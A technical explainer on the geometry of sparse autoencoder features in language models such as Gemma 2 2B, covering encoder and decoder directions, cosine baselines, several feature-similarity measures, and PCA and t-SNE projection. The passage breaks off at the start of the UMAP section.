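# Visualising and geometrically analysing sparse autoencoder features

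## Sparse autoencoder features as directions in space

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few features taken from a long list called a dictionary. Each feature has a direction in the space of internal states, so a dictionary can be pictured as thousands or millions of arrows in a space of perhaps a few thousand dimensions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks compute their outputs, measure the angles between these arrows, plot them in two dimensions, and look for arrows in one layer that correspond to arrows in another.

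### Activations and hook points

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passing each one through a stack of layers. At any stage, the model's state for a token is a list of numbers called an activation vector, or activation. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and its main vector for each token has 2,304 entries. That vector can be seen as a point in 2,304-dimensional space or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

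In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, this main vector is the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their output back to it. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe the stream in *Gemma Scope* as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones, and note that a single block usually supplies only a small fraction of the total. Because outputs are added, a vector from layer 5 is still part of the sum when layer 20 reads from the stream, unless something in between has cancelled it.

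A hook point is the place where researchers record activations. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, uses three per layer: the output of the attention heads before their final linear map, the output of the MLP after normalisation, and the residual stream after the MLP. The main release has more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Directions from different hook points are not always comparable. The MLP output goes directly into the residual stream and shares its coordinates. The attention output must first pass through the heads' final linear map, so the angle between an attention feature and a residual-stream feature is meaningful only after that map is applied to the attention feature.

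### More concepts than dimensions

Activations in the residual stream can't be interpreted one coordinate at a time, because no coordinate has a special role. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that one could scramble the coordinates with a random invertible linear map, undo the change in the weights that follow, and have an identical model. Inside an MLP, the coordinates (the neurons) do have a special role, but many of them still respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs.

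Under the linear representation hypothesis, the usual alternative, concepts correspond to directions, and an activation that contains several concepts is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

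A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Language models seem to represent far more features than they have dimensions, and superposition is the hypothesis that networks do this by using almost perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues built a toy network that had to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, meaning that each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

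The drawback is that features interfere with one another. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active, each of its neighbours also appears to be active at about 0.3 of that feature's strength. Sparsity makes this tolerable because rarely active features rarely interfere with one another, and a nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of noise.

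Elhage and colleagues said explicitly that they did not know how far this carries over to real networks, and the question is still open. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish the weak linear hypothesis that some concepts are directions, which has good support, from the strong hypothesis that all concepts are, which is false for some models. They also leave open whether superposition is the right theory or merely a useful one. A dictionary is best treated as a proposed way to decompose activations, and that uncertainty extends to its geometry.

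### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature activations f(x), and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. For a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with 16,384 features, x has 2,304 entries, f(x) has 16,384, and typically far fewer than 2,304 of those are non-zero. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

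L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, S, penalises feature activity. Early SAEs used the sum of the feature activations (the L1 penalty), while the Gemma Scope SAEs use the number of non-zero activations (the L0 penalty). The constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

There are three common choices for σ. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. TopK keeps the K largest values and zeroes the others, which enforces sparsity without a penalty. JumpReLU zeroes everything below a positive threshold, learned separately for each feature, and leaves the rest unchanged.

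In the L1 version, halving a feature's encoder weights and offset while doubling its decoder weights shrinks the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Designers prevent this by either holding every decoder vector at length 1 or weighting the penalty by decoder length. A decoder vector's length is therefore largely a matter of convention, which is one reason geometric analysis focuses on direction.

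The reconstruction is never exact, so every map of the dictionary leaves out whatever the dictionary misses. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that used a dictionary of 16 million features in GPT-4. When the reconstruction replaced the real activation, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

A feature in this sense is a learned unit, distinct from the concept, or human idea, that it seems to stand for. Many papers, including *Gemma Scope*, call the learned unit a "latent" to make the same distinction.

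### One feature, two directions

Feature i corresponds to row i of W_enc and column i of W_dec. (Some papers transpose the matrices, which swaps rows and columns.) The row is the feature's encoder direction. The SAE takes the dot product of this vector with the activation and adds an offset, and the result determines whether and how strongly the feature fires. The column is its decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it fires. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the pair as reading and writing.

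A feature's encoder and decoder directions can differ because of interference between features. Suppose, in two dimensions, that one concept has the direction d₁ = (1, 0) and another has d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder for the first concept reused d₁, it would return 0.6 on the activation (0.6, 0.8), which contains only the second concept. The vector w = (1, −0.75) avoids this false alarm because it returns 1 on d₁ and exactly 0 on d₂. The decoder still has to be d₁, since that is what the first concept contributes to the activation. The cosine between w and d₁ is 0.8. A threshold could also remove the false alarm, but it would miss weak instances of the first concept. With more features than dimensions, no encoder direction can cancel every other feature, so the directions learned in training are a compromise.

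Measured gaps are about this large or larger. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, a reimplementation on a one-layer model, reports a median cosine of 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder directions, excluding features that almost never fire. Liu and Deng found a mean cosine of about 0.8 in most layers of Gemma 2 9B and about 0.55 in early layers. The values were clearly lower for SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the agreement in Gemma may come from initialisation, because the encoder in *Gemma Scope* starts as a copy of the decoder.

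A gap between the two vectors can also be a symptom of a bad feature. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) compute the dot product of the two vectors, which they call the alignment score. In every SAE design they examined, some features scored near 1 and others near 0, and they take the features near 0 to be artefacts. The score correlates at 0.65 with whether a second SAE rediscovers the feature, but only at 0.32 with how well an automatic explanation fits it, so it predicts a feature's stability better than its interpretability. Unlike the cosine, the score depends on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle between them. In the two-dimensional example, the dot product of w and d₁ is exactly 1 even though the vectors point in different directions.

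A map of encoder directions can look completely different from a map of decoder directions. In the one-layer replication, about 60% of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction (97.5% had a cosine above 0.95 with their average), but their decoder directions scattered widely. A map of encoder directions would therefore show a tight cluster that a map of decoder directions would not. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a feature's decoder direction can also match a known concept exactly even though its encoder almost never gets it through TopK selection. Such a feature looks successful on a decoder map but is rarely active in use. This second mismatch is more likely to mislead readers because most published geometry relies on decoder directions.

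### Cosine similarity and what chance looks like

The standard measure of how close two directions are is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The encoder uses the dot product without dividing by the vectors' lengths, so a feature can fire more strongly just because the activation is long. Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue in *Size Doesn't Matter* that this wastes part of the dictionary on features that track length, and propose an encoder that blends in the cosine. Cosine similarity is the usual choice for comparing features, alongside measures based on when features fire or how they affect the output.

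A cosine between two directions means little unless we know what cosines unrelated directions typically have. If we rotate two random unit vectors in n dimensions so that the first lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n, and each coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative. The cosine of two random directions therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n.

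In the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√2304 = 1/48, or about 0.02. If the 16,384 features in a dictionary pointed in random directions, a feature's cosine with its nearest neighbour would be about 0.08, four standard deviations above zero. The closest of all 134 million pairs would have a cosine of about 0.12. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore more than fourteen standard deviations from zero, although the corresponding angle of 73 degrees looks close to a right angle.

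The same 0.3 is unremarkable in a smaller space. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Bright Liu trained SAEs on a 128-dimensional transformer that does modular arithmetic, and matched each feature to its closest counterpart in a dictionary from another training run. The average best match was 0.73, which is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries, so the random value was about 0.30. The formula also assumes that directions spread evenly over all n dimensions. If a dictionary of 2,304-dimensional vectors occupied only 128 of those dimensions, the 128-dimensional baseline would be the right one.

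Feature directions in learned dictionaries are more crowded than random directions. The blog post *Feature Geometry* compares the SAE decoder directions for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 random unit vectors and finds many more cosines beyond ±0.1 among the decoder directions, especially in the middle layers. A reader of the one-layer replication found similar crowding in 2,048 dimensions. The cosines between the replication's frequently firing features had a variance of 0.002, compared with 0.0005 for random directions.

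There is decent but not strong evidence that features with closer directions have more similar meanings. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares the decoder cosines of 95,206 feature pairs from 136 SAEs with the similarity of the features' explanations, which a language model wrote. The two were positively correlated in 130 of the SAEs, with a median rank correlation of about 0.43. Pairs with cosines above 0.7 had much more similar explanations than pairs with cosines below 0.3. So although a cosine of 0.3 in a large model is almost certainly not due to chance, it is a poor reason to give two features the same name.

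### What people use the geometry for

Much of the work aims to provide an overview, since nobody can read 16,384 feature descriptions, let alone a million. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) shows all 16,384 features of a Gemma Scope dictionary as points on a flat map, made with the projection method UMAP. The points are coloured by cluster, and a language model named the clusters. Much of the map concerns programming, which probably reflects the training text. Such a map works as a table of contents, so it can be useful even with a fair amount of distortion.

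An SAE represents an activation as a set of features with no arrangement among them. Sharkey and colleagues note, however, that the arrangement of features seems to reflect their meaning and function, and they count the failure to explain it among the method's main gaps. Researchers therefore look for clusters of related features, or for concepts, such as the days of the week, that lie around a circle. A two-dimensional plot can suggest such structure but can't establish that it exists in the high-dimensional space.

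Other researchers want to follow a feature through the network, to learn where a concept first appears and which later computations depend on it. This is awkward with standard SAEs because each hook point has its own dictionary with arbitrary numbering, so feature 512 at layer 11 has no connection to feature 512 at layer 12. Researchers can search the next dictionary for a feature with a similar direction. They can also take the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction, which it writes to the residual stream, with the later feature's encoder direction, which it uses to read from the stream. A large value means that what the first feature adds to the residual stream pushes the second towards firing, even if their decoder directions are dissimilar.

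## Ways to measure how similar two features are

Researchers compare features by their decoder directions, their encoder directions, the tokens they fire on, their effects on the model's output, or their written explanations. These measures can give different results. For example, two features can add the same vector to the reconstruction but never fire on the same token, or fire on exactly the same tokens but add perpendicular vectors. Anyone who draws a map of features or matches features between two dictionaries therefore has to choose which kind of similarity to measure.

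The choice of measure matters even when a dictionary reconstructs activations exactly. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that, even then, decoder similarity and co-activation do not constrain each other. For example, suppose every activation has the form (z, z). Two features with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct it exactly if both fire at strength z, so they always fire together even though their decoder cosine is 0. Conversely, a dictionary might have separate features for "Monday" in news reports and "Monday" in fiction, which never fire together but add the same vector and so have a decoder cosine of 1.

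### Decoder directions

Computing decoder cosine requires only the SAE's weights. Comparing all pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 features takes one matrix multiplication, which a modern graphics card finishes in seconds. Measuring co-activation requires running the model on a lot of text. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives two reasons for using decoder cosine: it takes less computation than co-activation, and the decoder direction captures a feature's effect on the reconstruction.

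That paper also checked the shortcut on two GPT-2 dictionaries, with 768 and 1,536 features. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder cosine and activation similarity agreed closely (R² = 0.87). This supports using the shortcut to match features across dictionaries, but the agreement probably doesn't carry over to pairs within one dictionary. Two dictionaries for the same activations can each have a copy of the same feature, and those copies will fire together. Within one dictionary, two copies firing at once would waste part of the sparsity budget. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) points out that a dictionary can include closely aligned directions as long as those features don't fire on the same input. Near-parallel neighbours on a map may therefore divide a concept's occurrences between them, like the two "Monday" features.

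The feature nearest to a concept may also not be specific to that concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found a handful of features in a production SAE that were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, and the pattern recurred in three batches of concepts.

Some SAE designs distort the cosine similarity between decoder vectors. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes dictionaries in which each decoder vector has only a few non-zero entries. A vector with 16 non-zero entries out of 1,024 can have a cosine of at most √(16/1024) = 0.125 with a vector spread evenly over all 1,024, even if their features fire on the same tokens. The paper compares firing patterns instead.

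A high decoder cosine also does not show that one feature influences another. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) notes that two earlier features can jointly make a later one fire even though each has a low cosine with it. The virtual weight, which pairs the earlier feature's decoder direction with the later one's encoder direction, comes closer to measuring influence.

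### Encoder directions

Encoder cosine also takes little compute, and compares the inputs that push two features towards firing. When each feature fires also depends on its own offset and sometimes its own threshold. If two features have identical encoder directions but different thresholds, one fires on only some of the tokens that the other fires on.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* argues against using the cosine similarity between encoder vectors to find redundant features. According to the paper, these vectors act as gates that must be nearly perpendicular to typical activations so that most features stay inactive, and this requirement affects the angles between them more than the features' meanings do. This is a good reason not to count duplicates this way, but a weaker reason to discard the measure altogether, since the encoder still selects the inputs that activate each feature.

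Rarely firing features cause the worst errors because their encoder directions are nearly identical. *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning* (Templeton, Batson and Henighan) reports that this shared direction is the same across random seeds. Matching features between two training runs by encoder cosine would therefore give these features high scores without evidence that they share a meaning.

For most ordinary features, comparing decoder directions gives similar matches to comparing encoder directions. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched Gemma Scope features to those of a domain-specific SAE, once by decoder and once by encoder. Most features with a high decoder similarity to their match also had a high encoder similarity, but a smaller group had different matches depending on which direction was used. A researcher who runs both matchings can treat the matches that differ as doubtful.

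### Alignment between a feature's own two directions

The alignment score introduced earlier, aᵢ = wᵢ · dᵢ, compares a feature's encoder direction with its own decoder direction. If the activation is exactly dᵢ, the vector the feature adds when it fires at strength 1, then the encoder returns aᵢ, ignoring offsets. A score of 1 means the feature detects its own contribution at the right strength, and 0 means it doesn't detect it at all.

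Since a score near 1 went with better features, Brzozowski and Chung proposed aligned training, which forces every score to be exactly 1. Each encoder vector starts as a free vector A, and the method adds just enough of the decoder direction d to satisfy the constraint:

w = A + αd, where α = (1 − A · d) / ‖d‖²

With d = (1, 0) and A = (0.4, −0.75), α is 0.6 and w is (1, −0.75), the encoder that avoided a false alarm on the concept (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier two-dimensional example. Weight tying, an older and stricter method, makes the encoder a copy of the decoder, which would set w to (1, 0) and bring back the false alarm. In Brzozowski and Chung's tests, weight tying reduced the number of dead features (those that never fire) but made reconstruction worse.

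Their main experiments trained SAEs on 50 million tokens, using Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. About 20% of features were dead in standard ReLU SAEs of the smallest size, and aligned training reduced that share to close to zero. It also improved reconstruction for both models at all three sizes. To measure stability, they trained each SAE from different random seeds, matched each feature to its nearest counterpart by decoder cosine similarity, and averaged the similarities. Aligned dictionaries agreed more closely across seeds than standard ones, and the difference appeared early in training and then grew.

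The evidence that individual features get better is weaker. The alignment score accounts for only about 10% of the variance in automatic interpretability, and forcing the score to 1 doesn't necessarily reproduce whatever made naturally aligned features good. On a benchmark that removes a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions, aligned training did better throughout on Pythia, but on Gemma standard SAEs did slightly better when about 110 or fewer features were active per token.

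High alignment between a feature's encoder and decoder directions can also be left over from initialisation. In *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), the encoder and decoder began as copies of each other, and the features with the highest cosine were nearly all dead, because training had hardly changed them. The score is therefore only useful alongside a feature's firing rate. In an aligned SAE, every feature has the same score, so it can't separate good features from bad ones.

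### Co-activation

Co-activation measures start from a count of the tokens on which two features fire. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two on/off patterns:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁ₓ n₀ₓ nₓ₁ nₓ₀)

Here n₁₁ is the number of tokens on which both features fire, n₀₀ is the number on which neither fires, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ are the numbers on which only one fires. The terms under the square root are the total numbers of tokens on which each feature fires and does not fire.

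Suppose that over 10,000 tokens two features fire 100 times each and 50 times together. At least one fires on 150 tokens, so the Jaccard similarity is 50/150 = 0.33. For the phi coefficient, n₁₁, n₁₀ and n₀₁ are all 50 and n₀₀ is 9,850, which gives (492,500 − 2,500) / 990,000, or about 0.49. Two independent features with these firing rates would fire together about once, giving a Jaccard similarity of 0.005 and a phi of about 0.

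A third measure, which Suvorikova and colleagues use, also takes the strength of firing into account. It multiplies the two activations on each token, averages the products, and divides by the features' typical strengths. If both features always fire at the same strength, it reduces to the number of joint firings divided by the square root of the product of the two totals. The measures can disagree sharply:

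| Tokens out of 10,000 | Jaccard | Phi | Strength-weighted, at equal strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100, together on 50 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 and 5,000, together on 2,500 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 and 100, together on 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The features in the middle row are independent, and only phi gives them a score of zero. In the bottom row, the rarer feature never fires without the more common one, as might happen with features for dogs and animals, yet all three scores are modest. A better way to find such pairs is to measure how often one feature fires when the other does. Researchers have also compared co-activation measures by how well they predict the layout of decoder directions.

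Co-activation doesn't require a shared coordinate system, so it can be used to compare quite different models. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) ran 10 million tokens through Pythia, a transformer, and Mamba, a state space model. It then matched each of 12,288 Mamba features to the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity. These scores ranged only from 0.234 to 0.411, and the paper acknowledges that it had no null model for them. Two independent features that each fire on a fraction p of tokens have an expected Jaccard similarity of p/(2 − p), so firing rates of roughly 40 to 60% could produce the whole range by chance. For rare features, the same scores would be strong evidence of similarity.

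*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* compares feature overlap with a random baseline. It counts a feature as new if its highest Jaccard similarity with any feature in a reference dictionary is below 0.1. It then draws 20 random token sets, each the same size as the set of tokens the feature fires on. Many of the random sets also scored below 0.1, so some features looked new only because they fire rarely. The real features still overlapped with the reference dictionary more than the random sets did.

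The amount of text limits what co-activation can measure. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 fires about 1,000 times in 10 million tokens, but only once in the worked example above. The kind of text can matter too. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs from different seeds on a very small model trained on children's stories, and measured 2.6% more disagreement on passages about family than on passages about animals. In three larger models, with ten seeds each, they couldn't distinguish the difference from zero.

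### Effects on the model's output

Two features that add different vectors may still have the same effect on the output, because later layers can turn both vectors into the same change. To measure a feature's effect, researchers remove it from an activation, run the rest of the model, and record the change in the logits, the scores the model gives to every possible next token. Suvorikova and colleagues compare two features by taking the dot product of their logit changes on each input, averaging over inputs, and dividing by the typical sizes of the changes.

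If the rest of the model acted as a fixed linear map J, this similarity would split into two factors:

effect similarity = co-activation × cos(Jd₁, Jd₂)

If two features have a strength-weighted co-activation of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.9 after the map, their effect similarity is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Effect similarity can't exceed co-activation here, so the two "Monday" features, which never fire together, would score zero even though they have the same effect whenever they fire. To test whether two features would have the same effect, one has to use the cosine alone.

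Real models aren't linear, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) measures how much that matters. In a context where a feature fires, its method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), runs the later layers twice, once from the full SAE reconstruction and once from the reconstruction without that feature. The difference in logits is the feature's effect in that context. FEGA collects these differences from up to 64 contexts per feature.

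Removing the feature always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder vector. How the later layers respond depends on the surrounding text, so the logit changes may still point in many directions. FEGA scales each change to length 1 and averages the cosines over all pairs of contexts. An average of at least 0.80 counts as a consistent one-dimensional effect, or "directed ray". FEGA does not classify features with fewer than eight usable contexts.

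The team applied FEGA to three SAEs, each with about 65,000 features, on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They first selected features that help the model recall which country a city is in. Only 5 of 7,715 eligible features had a consistent effect in the ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 in the TopK SAE, and 6 of 1,750 in the Matryoshka SAE, or about 0.2% overall. Another 14 to 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, usually confined to a few dimensions.

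Features for copying words, following rules given in the prompt and similar tasks had a consistent direction even less often, in three of 239 selections, some of which were the same feature chosen for several tasks. Yet removing nine of these features from the TopK SAE cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine comparably active features left it at 93.6% on average. Hoang and colleagues suggest that a copying feature has no fixed effect on the logits because the word to be copied keeps changing.

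The 0.80 cutoff is strict. A feature whose effects had an average cosine of 0.6 would fail, although unrelated effects in such a large space would have an average cosine close to zero. The experiment also covers only one layer of one model and features chosen for particular tasks. Even so, the result is a strong reason to check how much a feature's effects vary before representing it by one average effect vector.

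Measuring effects takes a lot of compute, because testing 16,384 features in 64 contexts each requires about a million runs through the later layers, plus the baselines. A faster approximation multiplies the decoder direction by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. Liu and Deng (2026) used a weight-based method of this kind in *Beyond Activation Patterns* and found that about a quarter of features directly predict output tokens. For the rest, much of the effect may pass through later layers, and *Query Lens* extends the approximation to include those routes. *Look Before You Steer* reports that the density of a feature's decoder neighbours also partly predicts how hard one must push the feature to change behaviour, with rank correlations as strong as −0.546.

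### Written explanations

Most public dictionaries come with a short description of each feature, written by a language model after reading passages on which the feature fires. To compare two features, researchers turn both descriptions into vectors with a text-embedding model and take the cosine similarity of the vectors. This works across any two layers or models, and it is the only one of these measures that compares concepts in human terms.

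The descriptions are based on inputs, so two features with matching labels may have different effects. Vague labels also create false similarity, since any two features described as "technical terms" will look alike. *DECODE* (2026) also describes cases where two features split one concept with no clear boundary. Accurate labels for the two features would then be almost identical, even if the features never fired together.

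Nobody knows the overall error rate of the labels. According to *DECODE*, SAE features have no ground-truth explanations to check against, and studies often inspect only about a hundred features by hand. The closest measurement comes from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), which trained models to describe features and used another language model to grade the descriptions against automatic labels. Of 100 descriptions that scored zero, 43.5% failed because the automatic label was poor, 11% because the grader was wrong, and 27% because the model being tested made a real mistake. The remaining features fired too rarely to describe well. These percentages cover only descriptions that disagreed with the labels, so the error rate among all labels should be lower.

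Label errors also affect the moderate correlation between decoder cosine similarity and explanation similarity in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. Random labelling mistakes would weaken the correlation, so the true link between direction and meaning could be stronger than measured. Vague labels shared by many features could raise or lower the correlation.

Dropping features that have no clear pattern before comparing labels can make the comparison more reliable. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses an intruder test, in which a judge must spot the one passage that doesn't belong with a feature's other examples. Scores from language-model and human judges had a rank correlation of 0.85. The test measures whether a feature's examples have something in common, but not whether its label is correct.

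### Choosing a measure

Identifying redundant features requires both decoder cosine similarity and co-activation. High values of both suggest a true duplicate, while high cosine similarity with almost no co-activation suggests a concept divided between the features. Even then, the boundary is unclear. In SAEs for the image models CLIP and DINO, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) found about 1,700 and 700 features, respectively, whose Jaccard similarity with a related feature exceeded 0.5, but could call them only potentially redundant.

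| Question | Suitable measure | Necessary check |
|---|---|---|
| Which features add similar vectors to the reconstruction? | Decoder cosine | Cosines of random directions in the same number of dimensions |
| Which features respond to similar directions in the activation? | Encoder cosine | Remove features that almost never fire |
| Which features fire on the same text, perhaps in different models? | Phi, or Jaccard with a null model | Enough firings of the rarer feature |
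| Which features change the output in the same way? | Similarity of logit changes on shared contexts | Spread of each feature's effects |
| Which features concern a given topic? | Similarity of explanations | Read the passages behind the labels |

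## How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP draw features in two dimensions

A Gemma 2 2B dictionary consists of 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, so drawing it on a page requires a projection, a rule that gives each feature a position in two dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the two axes along which the features vary most and drops the rest. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep each feature close to its nearest neighbours, but they don't preserve most of the other distances. The choice of vectors or similarity measure can change the map as much as the choice of method.

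### PCA

PCA starts by centring the features, which means subtracting their average direction d̄ from each one. The spread of the features along any unit vector u is then

variance(u) = (1/N) Σᵢ (u · (dᵢ − d̄))²

The first principal component, u₁, is the unit vector along which the variance is largest. The second, u₂, has the largest variance among the unit vectors perpendicular to u₁. PCA plots feature i at (u₁ · (dᵢ − d̄), u₂ · (dᵢ − d̄)).

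PCA projects the vectors onto a plane, so distances on the page can be shorter than the true distances but never longer. It has no settings to tune. Each axis is a direction in activation space, so axes fitted on one set of vectors can be reused for another, giving the two plots the same coordinates. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, a blog post that plots activations rather than SAE features, does this. In some cases it also keeps six components and plots all 15 pairs.

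Two principal components hold very little of the variance of a whole dictionary. If the 16,384 directions had no structure and were spread evenly over the space, each of the 2,304 dimensions would hold 1/2,304 of the variance, so any two would hold about 0.09%. A finite random sample varies slightly more in some directions than in others, and PCA picks the directions with the most variance. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices, the largest component holds about (1 + √(2304/16384))² = 1.89 times the average share, so the top two hold about 0.16%. The dictionary would look like a round blur in this plot, because two perpendicular unit vectors, which are 1.41 apart in the full space, would typically be only about 0.06 apart.

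Real dictionaries are more crowded than random directions, so their top components should capture more of the variance. But even if they captured ten times as much, they would still leave out more than 98% of it.

A large first component isn't necessarily informative either. In the one-layer replication, the rarely firing features made up roughly 60% of the total and shared almost the same encoder direction. If 60% of a set of unit vectors were identical and the rest were random, the first component would hold about 38% of the variance, and the plot would mostly show the split between the two groups.

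PCA works much better on a small group of features chosen in advance, such as features for the days of the week. Centring removes what the group has in common, so the components describe how its members differ. A small group also spans fewer dimensions, so a two-dimensional plot loses less. After centring, seven points always fit into six dimensions, so the top two components hold at least a third of the variance. With seven random directions, they would hold about 35%, so a plot that captures 40% is weak evidence that seven features lie near a plane. A plot that captures 90% would be much harder to get by chance.

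### t-SNE

PCA works with squared distances, so pairs of points that are far apart influence it most. In a dictionary those pairs are the least interesting, because most of them are nearly perpendicular and therefore about equally far apart. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) argue that for data near a curved surface, keeping very similar points close together is usually more important, and that a linear projection typically can't do this.

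t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) begins by turning distances into probabilities. For feature i, it gives every other feature j a probability of being picked as i's neighbour, which falls with distance along a bell curve:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all features other than i. Each feature has its own width σᵢ. The user chooses a perplexity, typically between 5 and 50, and the algorithm adjusts σᵢ until the probabilities have that perplexity. Perplexity is 2 raised to the entropy of the probabilities in bits, and it acts as a smooth count of neighbours. If 30 other features had equal probability and the rest had zero, the perplexity would be 30.

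For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(xᵢ, xⱼ). The constant cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction, which leaves

p(j|i) = exp(cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) / σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(cos(xᵢ, xₖ) / σᵢ²)

So only the differences between a feature's cosines matter, and σᵢ scales those differences so that the feature has the required number of neighbours. A feature with no others close to it therefore gets as many effective neighbours as one in a dense group.

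Next, the algorithm combines the two probabilities for each pair: pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2N. This guarantees that even an outlier has some influence on the layout. Similarity between positions yᵢ and yⱼ on the page follows a different curve:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

On the page, t-SNE measures closeness with the Student t-distribution (with one degree of freedom), which gives the method its name and falls off much more slowly than a bell curve. The slow decline compensates for the lack of room on a page. In 2,304 dimensions, 2,305 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a page only three can. The area around a point on the page is therefore too small for all the features that are moderately far from it. If t-SNE used a bell curve on the page as well, many weak attractions would pull the features together towards the centre of the map.

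If we ignore the sums in the denominators, two points whose similarity should be 0.01 would be 2.1 units apart under the bell curve exp(−‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) and almost 10 units apart under the t-distribution. Moderately distant features can therefore be placed far apart, which creates the wide gaps between clusters typical of t-SNE plots.

The algorithm then moves the points to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of similarities:

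KL = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Each pair of points acts as if joined by a spring, which pulls them together if pᵢⱼ is larger than qᵢⱼ and pushes them apart if it is smaller. Because pᵢⱼ multiplies the logarithm, separating two true neighbours increases the objective a lot, while placing two unrelated features side by side increases it relatively little. The points start at random positions very close together, so two runs can produce different maps. Van der Maaten and Hinton used 1,000 steps and multiplied every pᵢⱼ by 4 for the first 50, which makes clusters contract early and gives them space to move past one another.

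Running PCA before t-SNE is risky for dictionaries. "Visualizing Data using t-SNE" first reduced all its data to 30 dimensions with PCA, to save time and suppress noise, and reported no severe distortion of the distances. Its main examples were images, which vary mostly along a limited number of directions. In the structureless dictionary above, 30 components would hold only about 2% of the variance, and t-SNE would compute neighbours from that 2% alone. If a caption mentions t-SNE but not a preliminary PCA, readers can miss the larger of the two reductions.

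### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) from topology and category theory, but the computation has two fairly simple stages. UMAP first builds a network that links each feature to its neighbours, then arranges the network in two dimensions.

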